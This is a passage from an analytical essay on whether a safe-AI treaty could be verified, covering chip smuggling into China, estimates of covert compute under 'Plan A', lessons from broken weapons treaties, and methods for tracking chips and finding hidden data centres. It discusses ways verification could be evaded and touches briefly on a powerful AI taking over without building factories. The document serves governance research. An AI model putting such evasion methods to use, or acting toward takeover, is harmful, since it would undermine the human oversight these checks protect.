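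China has much less compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had about two million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's total. That would still be enough to train Grok 3 about sixty times a year. China's own factories won't close the gap soon. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

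American policy could change this. Early in 2026 the US loosened its rules on chips just below the frontier. Exporters could get licences to sell them to China if total shipments stayed below half of equivalent sales in the US, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By November, the US was tightening its limits again.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, so wide mostly because people outside the cloud companies know so little. The US sets no cap on such rentals, even for Nvidia's newest chips. Rented chips would be little use in an open breakout, because the owner could switch them off. A covert project that passed for an ordinary customer might do a lot of computing on them before that happened.

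### Governments that would have to smuggle

The American export controls provide the best evidence of what a state can get against its suppliers' will. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute, or 3% of the world's, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

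The researchers made this estimate in two ways. They first added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. They reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected. This gave a median of about 530,000. They then multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses about what reporters and police don't see.

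A single case accounts for about half of the alleged total. US prosecutors say employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which sent much of it to China. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Most of these allegations haven't been proven in court.

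Other evidence suggests that smuggling is extensive. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, again with a very wide range. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A US official has alleged that DeepSeek trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, despite the export ban. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the smuggling to resale through third countries, opaque vendor networks and weak screening at overseas chip factories.

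These figures don't carry over directly to a safe-AI agreement. Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so traders can advertise them and data centres can use them openly. An agreement that China had signed would make both the sale and the data centre illegal, and inspectors would be looking for them. But so far, brokers and front companies have done most of the Chinese smuggling. A government that organised it, using diplomatic bags and its own shipping lines, might smuggle more.

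Smaller states could try the same thing. Fortune (2026) describes a growing number of American smuggling cases and names Iran and Russia, along with China, as the targets of the controls. But some of the chips that reach Russia are cheap ones for cruise missiles and are useless for training AI. At the prices in the Supermicro case, half a million H100e would cost about $9 billion, and smugglers' customers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A rich oil state could afford that, but it would still need engineers who know how to run a cluster of that size, and recruiting them secretly is harder than smuggling chips.

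### Companies and factions

An AI company already has a working cluster, a trained model and people who know how to improve it. Its quickest way to forbidden AI would probably be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways this could happen, such as AI writing better AI software or designing better chips. A company hiding its work from the government couldn't easily have new chips made, so it would have to rely on software. That might be enough, because better software would get more out of the company's existing chips.

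*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could keep it secret if automated research produced extremely powerful AI within a few months. The company might well want to, but the post lists reasons it might fail. Training may require contact with customers, foreign intelligence services would probably find out, and each extra person who knows could leak it. Under an agreement, employees would have more reason to talk, because they would be reporting a crime. But automated research also needs fewer employees, and the company would only have to keep the secret until the project was finished.

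A faction in the army or the security services has guards, secrecy laws and perhaps a budget that parliament doesn't see, but few chips of its own. It would have to take over a data centre or find a company willing to help. It is most dangerous where the government already has a large military AI project, because then the chips and the soldiers are in the same place.

### Stolen and published weights

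Stealing a model's weights can save a small group years of work. Sixteen H100s running at 40% utilisation would take about fifteen years to train DeepSeek-V3 from scratch, but someone with a copy of the weights can start using the model the same day. Further training on the same sixteen chips would reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about six months.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes weaknesses in American AI developers' protection against theft and sabotage, in areas ranging from the hardware supply chain to the vetting of staff. Security under an agreement would have to be better, particularly under Plan A, where there would eventually be much better models to steal.

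However, stolen weights are most useful to someone who already has a covert project, because a thief still needs chips to run them. A criminal group with sixteen H100s could run a few copies of a large model at most, while a state with half a million hidden chips could run a great many and use them to work on the next model.

A rogue actor doesn't need to steal weights that a company has published. The MIRI draft leaves such models in use, which seems safe enough as long as nobody finds a way to make them much more capable. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research methods but not their new weights. When the AI Futures Project hosted a discussion of the scenario, one reader objected that a newly published technique might make an old open model dangerous. Another thought that models already in wide use probably couldn't cause a loss of control, however people combined them.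 That may be true with current techniques, but the first reader's objection was about future ones.

### How much could China hide under Plan A?

*Introducing Plan A* gives the most detailed estimate for a covert project. Under the plan, the two governments would locate 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could, the paper estimates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage.

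Other figures for the same scenario are quite different. In the branch where China attempts a covert project, it has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. A reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's supplement on covert projects as giving a range of 0.1% to 1.4%. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100e.

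| Figure | What it measures | H100e, if the world has 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Chips that the two governments fail to locate | 3 million |
| 0.1% to 1.4% | What China could divert without giving the US unambiguous evidence (80% range) | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 0.75% | The median for a secret project, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million |
| 0.25% | The hidden stock in the story's covert-project branch | 500,000 |

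The 1.5% is best read as a rounded worst case, since it is just above the top of the range and Alexander presents it as the most that China could hide. The story's covert project is fairly unlucky, with a third of the median. The range assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the US also carries out its side competently. These figures are shares of "AI-relevant compute", which AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario from the same group, limits to chips at least about a quarter as efficient as the H100. If Plan A uses the same definition, older chips and most gaming hardware don't count.

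Alexander also applies the 98.5% to China's own chips in one passage and to all chips in another. If it applies to China's chips alone, the remaining 1.5% would be only 30,000 H100e, because China had about two million at the end of 2025. Smugglers had already brought in about 22 times that number, though mostly for data centres that made little effort to hide from inspectors.

Half a million chips is only 0.25% of the declared total of 200 million, but it is almost as many as xAI had at the end of 2025 and could train Grok 3 fifteen times a year. If the declared data centres keep growing, the hidden share will shrink every year even though the hidden project keeps all its chips. A government could therefore truthfully announce that 99.9% of the world's compute was under inspection while the remaining 0.1% was enough to train a model far beyond MIRI's limit.

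A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* made the same point with a comparison to the brain. If a human brain needs a petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP) per second, 1.5 million H100e could run the equivalent of at least 1.5 million brains, which seems like a lot of researchers for a secret project. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and today's AI may be much less efficient than a brain, so the project could still fail. But the comparison shows why a small percentage shouldn't be reassuring by itself.

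### Why the group still expects it to take a decade

Another reader couldn't understand why the story's covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work. Without a deal, the race would produce superintelligence in 2031. The pause takes full effect early in 2030, yet the covert project doesn't succeed until about 2044.

The group answers that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it. In a race, around half of the 200 million chips would be working on AI research, 200 times as many as in the hidden project. If progress were proportional to chips, the project would need 200 years to match one year of the race. An estimate of ten to fifteen years therefore already assumes that the project gets much more out of each chip, partly by copying methods that the declared companies publish. Plan A is meant to limit this by having those companies improve mainly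 by adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that China wouldn't find it worth trying. A reader of its newsletter replied that China might gain from the deal anyway, because it slows America down. China would then lose little by cheating as well. The objection is fair if China expects little punishment, but the American slowdown would probably end as soon as the US found the project.

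The group is not very confident about any of these numbers. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate also depends on the starting date more than the 98.5% figure suggests. The story's deal begins about a year before AI can take over the programming work at an AI company. If the deal began after that point, the covert project would start with AI that could already do much of its research, and the group would be considerably more worried.

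### What better methods would do

The MIRI draft relies on a threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which is at the low end of published estimates. The highest is about sixtyfold. The estimates vary so widely partly because it is hard to tell when two models are equally capable.

Suppose superintelligence would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods available when the agreement begins. This is the size of Berg and Ho's national training run, and the true figure could be far higher or lower. A project with half a million H100s would need 32 years to do that much computation. But it could wait until better methods made a one-year run enough. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the wait is log(32)/log(g) years. If g is 3, the wait is about 3.2 years, and the project would finish about 4.2 years after the agreement begins.

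| Yearly improvement in methods | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 years | 32 years | 11 years |
| 1.5 times | 13.5 years | 9.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 3 times | 5.6 years | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |

The number of hidden chips matters less the faster methods improve. If methods improve 1.5-fold a year, inspectors who found half of the chips would delay the project by about 20 months. The delay would be less than eight months at threefold a year and two months at sixtyfold. The same is true of errors in the other inputs. Chips scattered over many small sites might achieve only 20% utilisation instead of 40%, which has the same effect as losing half of them. Using 8-bit arithmetic, as Berg and Ho assume for the national project, would roughly double the speed and bring the date forward by the same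 amount.

Plan A's estimate of a decade is hard to reconcile with methods improving threefold a year. At that rate, a project with 500,000 chips would take ten years only if superintelligence needed about 10³² FLOP by the original methods, 600 times as much as in the example. Otherwise, methods would have to improve much more slowly under the deal, which is what Plan A is meant to achieve. If they improved 1.5 times a year, the project in the example would take 9.5 years. Plan A's model is more elaborate than this, but the decade seems to depend at least as much on slowing research as on finding chips.

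Copying outside research would speed up a covert project. If it relied on its own few researchers, it might improve its methods 1.5-fold a year, but if it could copy from many active researchers elsewhere, it might improve them threefold. In the example, copying would save it more than five years. Plan A would make copying easy by requiring companies to publish their methods. The MIRI draft would restrict dangerous research, leaving less to copy, but spies could still steal some of it.

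A smarter starting model could have a similar effect. If AI assistants let a project make two years of progress in one, its methods would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and half a million chips would need about 2.6 years instead of 4.2. This is a simple version of the group's worry about starting late. It is also why a ruler might steal a model before starting to train.

Chips also wear out. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario thought most break after about five years of use, and asked what a covert project would do if it couldn't replace them. If that's right, half a million chips could perform only about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in their working lives, less than a sixth of what the example requires without better methods. This would seriously hinder slow projects, but a project that finished in four years would barely be affected, and one that needed its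 chips only for the final year could keep some in storage.

Hidden chips could give their owner a bigger advantage during a long halt. One of the Plan A scenario's writers argues that under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips wouldn't give their owner much of an advantage, because everyone else would have advanced AI too. If the world had dismantled its chip industry instead, the same project might by 2040 have improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, with nobody close behind. The commenter who had proposed the dismantling was less worried, because in a world without advanced chips or robots, even a very capable AI would probably have to build factories before it could take over, and other countries would see them. This argument works only if the AI can't find a way to take over without factories.

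### A method that needs few chips

All of these estimates assume that powerful AI will keep needing a lot of compute. Some critics of Plan A disagree, and expect researchers to find a different kind of learning algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that once such a method was developed, tens of thousands of actors around the world could probably use it. Smuggling statistics would then be irrelevant, because a university or a medium-sized company would already have enough chips.

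A reader of the AI Futures Project's newsletter expects analogue computers to be a million to ten billion times as efficient as digital chips, because they let physical processes do calculations that digital chips have to simulate. The reader thinks a handheld one might run today's best models on 20 watts by the early 2030s. This depends on laboratory devices scaling up, which many promising devices never do. If they did, an agreement that counted H100 chips would need rewriting quickly.

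Plan A accepts that a new method would be a serious problem. Its scenario says that any new paradigm would go straight to covert projects and that nobody could undo that. It gives two reasons to think the danger is manageable. Companies that had to publish their discoveries would have less to gain from looking for them, and regulators could steer research towards improvements that only help people with large clusters.

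Critics answer that researchers have often given their best ideas away. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. According to a participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion, one author has since conceded part of this, agreeing in a podcast interview that slowing research would depend mostly on regulation, and not on publication alone.

One participant who sided with the authors estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it helps mainly in very large training runs. If so, a covert project could copy the world's best methods and still gain much less from them than the declared companies do. In the example, the project would be closer to the row for 1.5 times a year than to the row for three. But the estimate describes progress with the present kind of AI, and the critics worry about a different kind.

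## How were earlier arms treaties broken?

A covert AI project would probably have to stay hidden for several years. Governments have kept banned weapons programmes secret for more than a decade.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. Richard Nixon signed it for the US in April 1972 and it took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The other well-known violators broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five that the treaty allows to have them. The other members must also declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify the declarations through checks called safeguards.

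| State | Forbidden | What it did | Hidden for | What exposed it | What others did, and the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Biological weapons | Ran a huge programme behind a civilian front | About 14 years | Defectors | Protests, then help with conversion. Russia admitted part of it in 1992. |
| Iraq | Nuclear weapons, undeclared material | Enriched uranium in secret | About 10 years | A lost war, a defector, inspectors | Forced dismantling, complete by 1994 |
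| North Korea | The same | Separated more plutonium than it declared | About 3 years | Inspectors' measurements | Talks, aid and sanctions. It tested a bomb in 2006. |
| Syria | The same | Built a secret reactor | About 6 years | Foreign intelligence | Israel bombed it in 2007. |
| Iran | The same | Hid enrichment work and plants | About 18 years | An exile group, foreign intelligence | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, strikes in 2025 and 2026. Unresolved. |
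| Libya | The same | Bought enrichment equipment in secret | About 20 years | Intelligence on its suppliers | Talks. It gave the programme up in 2003. |

### The Soviet Union: a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In April 1974, two years after signing it, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian biotechnology network and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people.

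In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the programme when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers had earlier complained about clogged filters. Senior officers learned of the leak, but city officials and the defence ministry in Moscow did not. The authorities then blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Western governments alleged a breach of the convention but couldn't prove it, and Moscow took thirteen years to admit the accident.

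In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at the Soviet agency Biopreparat, defected to Britain and described a biological weapons programme ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. The agency's second-ranking scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992 and confirmed his account. According to *Nuclear blindness*, the US and Britain were still openly challenging Russia about offensive work in 1993, and years later Western experts had not been able to visit the defence ministry's own laboratories.

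### Iraq: inspectors in the wrong buildings

Inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the areas Iraq had declared took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Much of the secret work went on in the other buildings. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, two of the later inspectors, estimates that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection but never did, and no government gave it a reason to.

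Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. Iraq tried to raise the share mainly with calutrons, which use a magnet to bend a beam of uranium so that the lighter atoms separate from the heavier ones. The US had used calutrons in the 1940s and then dropped them. American analysts discounted the possibility of Iraq using something so slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. But Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity and improved the old design with modern computer controls. It ordered the magnet cores from Europe as rough castings, which aroused no suspicion, and finished them at home.

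People who count AI chips could make the same mistake if they ignore older, less efficient ones, since a ruler with spare power stations might not mind wasting electricity.

The programme came to light only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The ceasefire gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and an engineer who had fled told them about the calutrons. Iraq still tried to hide the equipment. Whenever inspectors gave a few hours' notice, they found an empty site or a locked gate. On 28 June 1991 they arrived at a military compound without notice. While guards held the team at the entrance, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Others drove after the convoy and photographed it, and Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq declared its enrichment programme nine days later. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was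 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, though only 8 of the main plant's planned 70 machines were running when the war began.

The IAEA had practically finished destroying Iraq's nuclear programme by early 1994. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) notes that the Security Council had expected this to take 45 days. Baute ran the agency's Iraq office, so he had reason to praise its work, but later evidence from outside the agency also supports it. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The US invaded anyway, and its own search team later found nothing to contradict the agency. An AI agreement could also fail if its inspectors were right but a powerful member didn't believe them.

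### North Korea and Syria

North Korea was caught cheating almost as soon as inspections began. It joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't bring safeguards into force until 1992. The first inspections showed that it had separated more plutonium than it claimed (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

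In 1994 North Korea agreed with the US to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the US accused North Korea in 2002 of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Other governments tried threats, aid and sanctions without success in the fourteen years between the first warning and the test, and they might have only a few months to stop a covert AI project.

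Syria built an undeclared reactor in the desert, with North Korean help according to the US, and the inspectors did not detect it. Israeli intelligence did, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in September 2007. Syria then cleared the ruins and put up another building. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the site had "very likely" held a reactor, partly because the bombing and the clean-up had removed most of the evidence. By then Syria was sliding into civil war, and Baker notes that little diplomacy followed.

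### Iran, from Natanz to the present war

Iran's early enrichment work stayed secret for about 18 years. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a plant under construction at Natanz. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier, apparently because it knew the plant had been discovered.

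Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran ignored most of what the resolutions required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). A 2015 deal with the US and five other powers worked better. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran kept enrichment to 3.67%, gave up most of its stockpile and accepted closer inspection. The first leader to abandon the deal was an elected president, Donald Trump, who openly took the US out in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and reached 60% enrichment in 2021.

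On 12 June 2025, one day before a planned visit by inspectors, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, the US joined, and the visit never took place. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that nobody outside Iran has confirmed the plant's exact location. The US and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that continues as a blockade.

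The strikes damaged the known plants, and the IAEA's director told the Security Council in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of rebuilding there. They also left the agency unable to monitor most of the programme. Before June 2025, its inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily. Now they can't find 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or another 8,600 kg at lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The 60% stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

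Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) probably wanted access to judge how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The suspicion is convenient for Iran, but military action has twice followed IAEA findings. A state that expects an attack will see a list of its declared sites as a list of targets, and it would see a list of its data centres the same way.

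Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. A June 2026 memorandum between the US and Iran would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The IAEA's director expected inspectors to return, but Tehran said they could return only after a final deal. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. By early December Trump was saying the US no longer needed an agreement, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

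### Two states that gave up

Libya joined the NPT and then spent decades trying to evade it, with little success. In the 1990s it began buying enrichment equipment from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold designs and parts to several governments. Muammar Gaddafi opened secret talks with Britain and the US in March 2003. That October the two countries' intelligence services arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Gaddafi renounced the nuclear weapons programme. American aircraft and ships then took the equipment away.

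People still argue over whether sanctions, the invasion of Iraq or the seized ship did most to persuade Gaddafi to give up his weapons programme. The programme didn't work, which may also have made it easy to give up. He died in the 2011 uprising, after NATO had bombed his forces.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs while outside the NPT, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed the program in 1993. It broke no treaty by building them, so its equivalent under an AI agreement would be a country that stayed out at first, then gave up what it had built and joined. South Africa disarmed without a foreign army forcing it to, at a time when its government expected to hand over power at home and saw fewer threats on its borders.

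### Who found out, and did it help?

Inspectors did well at sites that states had declared. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a large amount of nuclear material from a safeguarded site. But they missed secret sites in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, because ordinary safeguards were not designed to find them. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report such sites, and that most countries couldn't build a complete fuel supply of their own. They also thought that governments would never accept unrestricted searches of their territory.

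Defectors and spies therefore found most of the violations. Satellites were more useful once somebody knew what to look for. American pilots hit Iraq's main calutron plant early in the 1991 war without knowing what it was, and photographs became informative only when they showed hundreds of people rushing to remove the equipment. Baute later also had commercial satellite images of Iraq, but found them far from enough to show whether nuclear work was going on.

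Exposure alone stopped none of the six programmes. Iraq had lost a war, an air raid destroyed Syria's reactor, and the Soviet state collapsed. Libya gave in under heavy pressure. North Korea carried on, and it had less reason to fear an attack because its artillery could hit Seoul. A ruler might therefore keep a covert AI project going after it was discovered if other states couldn't agree on how to respond.

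The IAEA learned from Iraq, and in 1997 it began offering states an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places at short notice and take samples there. Inspectors using the protocol found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, at least some of them after tips from other governments. Baker counts no known major failure of safeguards that included the protocol. But Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it, so the system has barely been tested. Even a system that caught only half of all cheats would have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one attempt.

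### The programmes missing from the record

The cases in the table are a biased sample because they include only programmes that became public. Baker cites a count of seven states that sought nuclear weapons despite having promised not to as members of the NPT. If outsiders eventually learn of three in four such programmes, about two more would remain unknown.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear weapons programs remain secret. States often want the bomb for deterrence or prestige, which both require others to know about it. New governments also tend to reveal what old ones hid, as happened to varying degrees in South Africa, Brazil and Yugoslavia. The first reason is weaker for AI, since a ruler hoping for superintelligence would want to keep the project secret until it was finished. The second depends on a change of government, which takes time, and a successful project might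 ensure that no new government ever came to power.

The record also leaves out rulers who never tried because they expected to be caught. Suppose twenty rulers want a nuclear bomb. Inspections deter sixteen of them, and the other four build secret sites that inspectors miss for years. The record would show only the four failures, even though inspections had prevented 80% of the attempts. Nobody can count the deterred rulers, and some rulers who held back may have had other reasons, such as cost or an alliance with a nuclear power.

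These two gaps skew the evidence in opposite directions, so the six cases can't give a success rate for treaties. They do show that a determined state can hide a large industrial project for a decade, but that secrecy isn't enough to make the project succeed. Iraq had ten years and billions of dollars and still didn't build a bomb. No state is known to have acquired one while the NPT bound it not to.

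### Counting chips and counting uranium

In some ways, AI chips are easier to keep track of than uranium, because only a few companies can make the best chips, while many countries have uranium in the ground. Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported, some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some from its own phosphate ore.

A few missing chips also matter less than a little missing uranium. The IAEA's alarm threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, roughly enough for one bomb, and critics think a bomb could take much less. A violator would need thousands of chips, but the world will have far more chips to count, so a dangerous number could be a tiny share of the total.

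Uranium is also easier to check than chips in other ways. It leaves particles that a swab can pick up long after the equipment has gone, whereas an empty data centre shows little about what its chips computed. A laboratory can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring the enrichment, but the same chips can train either a model for reading X-rays or a forbidden one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on all sides can accept, and that nobody has an equivalent for the harm a model might do. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by limiting compute.

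The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a trained AI model can be copied. Khan's customers bought designs, but they still had to build thousands of centrifuges and find uranium to feed them. Inspectors ended Iraq's programme by destroying its equipment and removing its nuclear material. Destroying a data centre doesn't end an AI project if someone has a copy of the model weights and access to other chips.

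Baker is cautiously hopeful, though his conclusion covers only AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. He thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on training such AI would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. The US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so countries should be able to list their data centres. His rough estimates put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards. He says engineers would first need secure ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data, and governments would need to start a limited inspection system they could strengthen quickly.

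He wrote this in 2023, when governments gave AI security a low priority, and the engineering he asks for is still the hard part. The history of nuclear inspections also complicates his advice to start small. Inspections improved greatly after 1991 because Iraq had nearly built a bomb under the old ones, and the world had time to find out and change the rules. Governments could fix a safe-AI agreement after a failure in the same way only if the first serious violator was also slow or unsuccessful.

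## Could a hidden AI project be found?

Inspectors under a safe-AI agreement, unlike early nuclear inspectors, would have to look for undeclared sites from the start. Most proposals would have them begin with chips rather than buildings.

### Following the chips

Inspectors could start counting AI chips at each factory, recording every chip as it leaves. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put the number of relevant factories at fewer than twenty.

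After that, each owner reports when a chip changes hands, moves or goes to scrap. Inspectors visit the data centres where the records place the chips, count them, and install cameras so that nobody can carry them out unseen. They then subtract the chips they can account for from the number shipped. Suppose a factory has shipped 100,000 chips. The inspectors find 92,000 in declared data centres and 3,000 with small users whom the agreement exempts, and they see proof that owners destroyed another 4,000. The remaining 1,000 are either a mistake in the records or part of a covert project.

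*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, rather than every chip, from manufacture to destruction. If 1% of registered chips were not where they should be, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000. These sample sizes hardly change with the total number of chips, so the check would stay practical as the industry grows. However, it can only detect missing chips that were registered.

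No such register exists yet, and millions of chips are already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it isn't very reassuring, because the covert project in the Plan A story has only half a million H100e.

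Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold. Most computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes it easier to find. But smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments that see an agreement coming may set some chips aside before it starts. Other chips may be in military data centres that no army wants to open to foreigners. Barnett points out that even an honest government would have the problem of convincing its rivals that its bases contain no hidden chips. He also thinks governments may never be able to recover chips once they have spread widely.

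Future chips could help by reporting their location. A trusted server sends the chip a question that it can answer only with a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 km away. Scher and Thiergart worry mainly that someone could steal the key and use it to answer from somewhere else. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that owners can't add the feature to many existing chips, so those chips couldn't report their location this way for as long as they last.

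### Why not just look for the buildings?

Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, think tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres, mainly because a dangerous data centre may be too small to notice. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so one more building of that size wouldn't attract much attention. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so in five years the same computing power might need a tenth of the electricity, provided the violator could get the new chips.

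A search for buildings would also bother many people who have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who demanded entry to every large data centre would mostly find ordinary servers, some of them holding government secrets. The factories, in contrast, are few and easy to identify.

Some researchers recommend watching construction as well as checking chip records, because a search for buildings might find chips that never appeared in any record. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods of detection. A country can use five of them, including satellite images and financial intelligence, without the suspect's permission.

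| Method | What it can detect | Intrusion | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | Low, since satellites already pass overhead | Small or concealed sites, and sites that resemble other industry |
| Electricity use | A large load that no known customer explains | Moderate, if it requires access to grid data | Small sites and sites with their own power supply |
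| Suppliers', customs and bank records | Unexplained purchases of chips and other equipment | Moderate, because records contain trade secrets | Front companies, domestic production and old stock |
| Challenge inspections | What is in a building on the day | High, especially at military sites | Inspectors must know where to go and get in quickly |
| Intelligence | Plans and messages as well as places | High, and usually without consent | Small, well-guarded groups, and evidence that an agency can't show to others |
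| Informants | What the project is for and who ordered it | Low, if they report only violations | Fear, loyalty and staff who know only their own part |

Some of these methods have a long history in other fields. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether officials were exaggerating. From 2011, a treaty let the US and Russia inspect each other's nuclear facilities at short notice up to 18 times a year. But those inspectors chose from a list of nuclear bases, while inspectors looking for a hidden data centre would first need a tip about where to look.

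Detection methods that are weak alone can still support each other. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre built under water to hide it from satellites, but only a few companies know how to build one, and any of their employees might report it. Baker and colleagues still treat satellite images and searches of suspected sites only as supplements, because a careful state could get around them.

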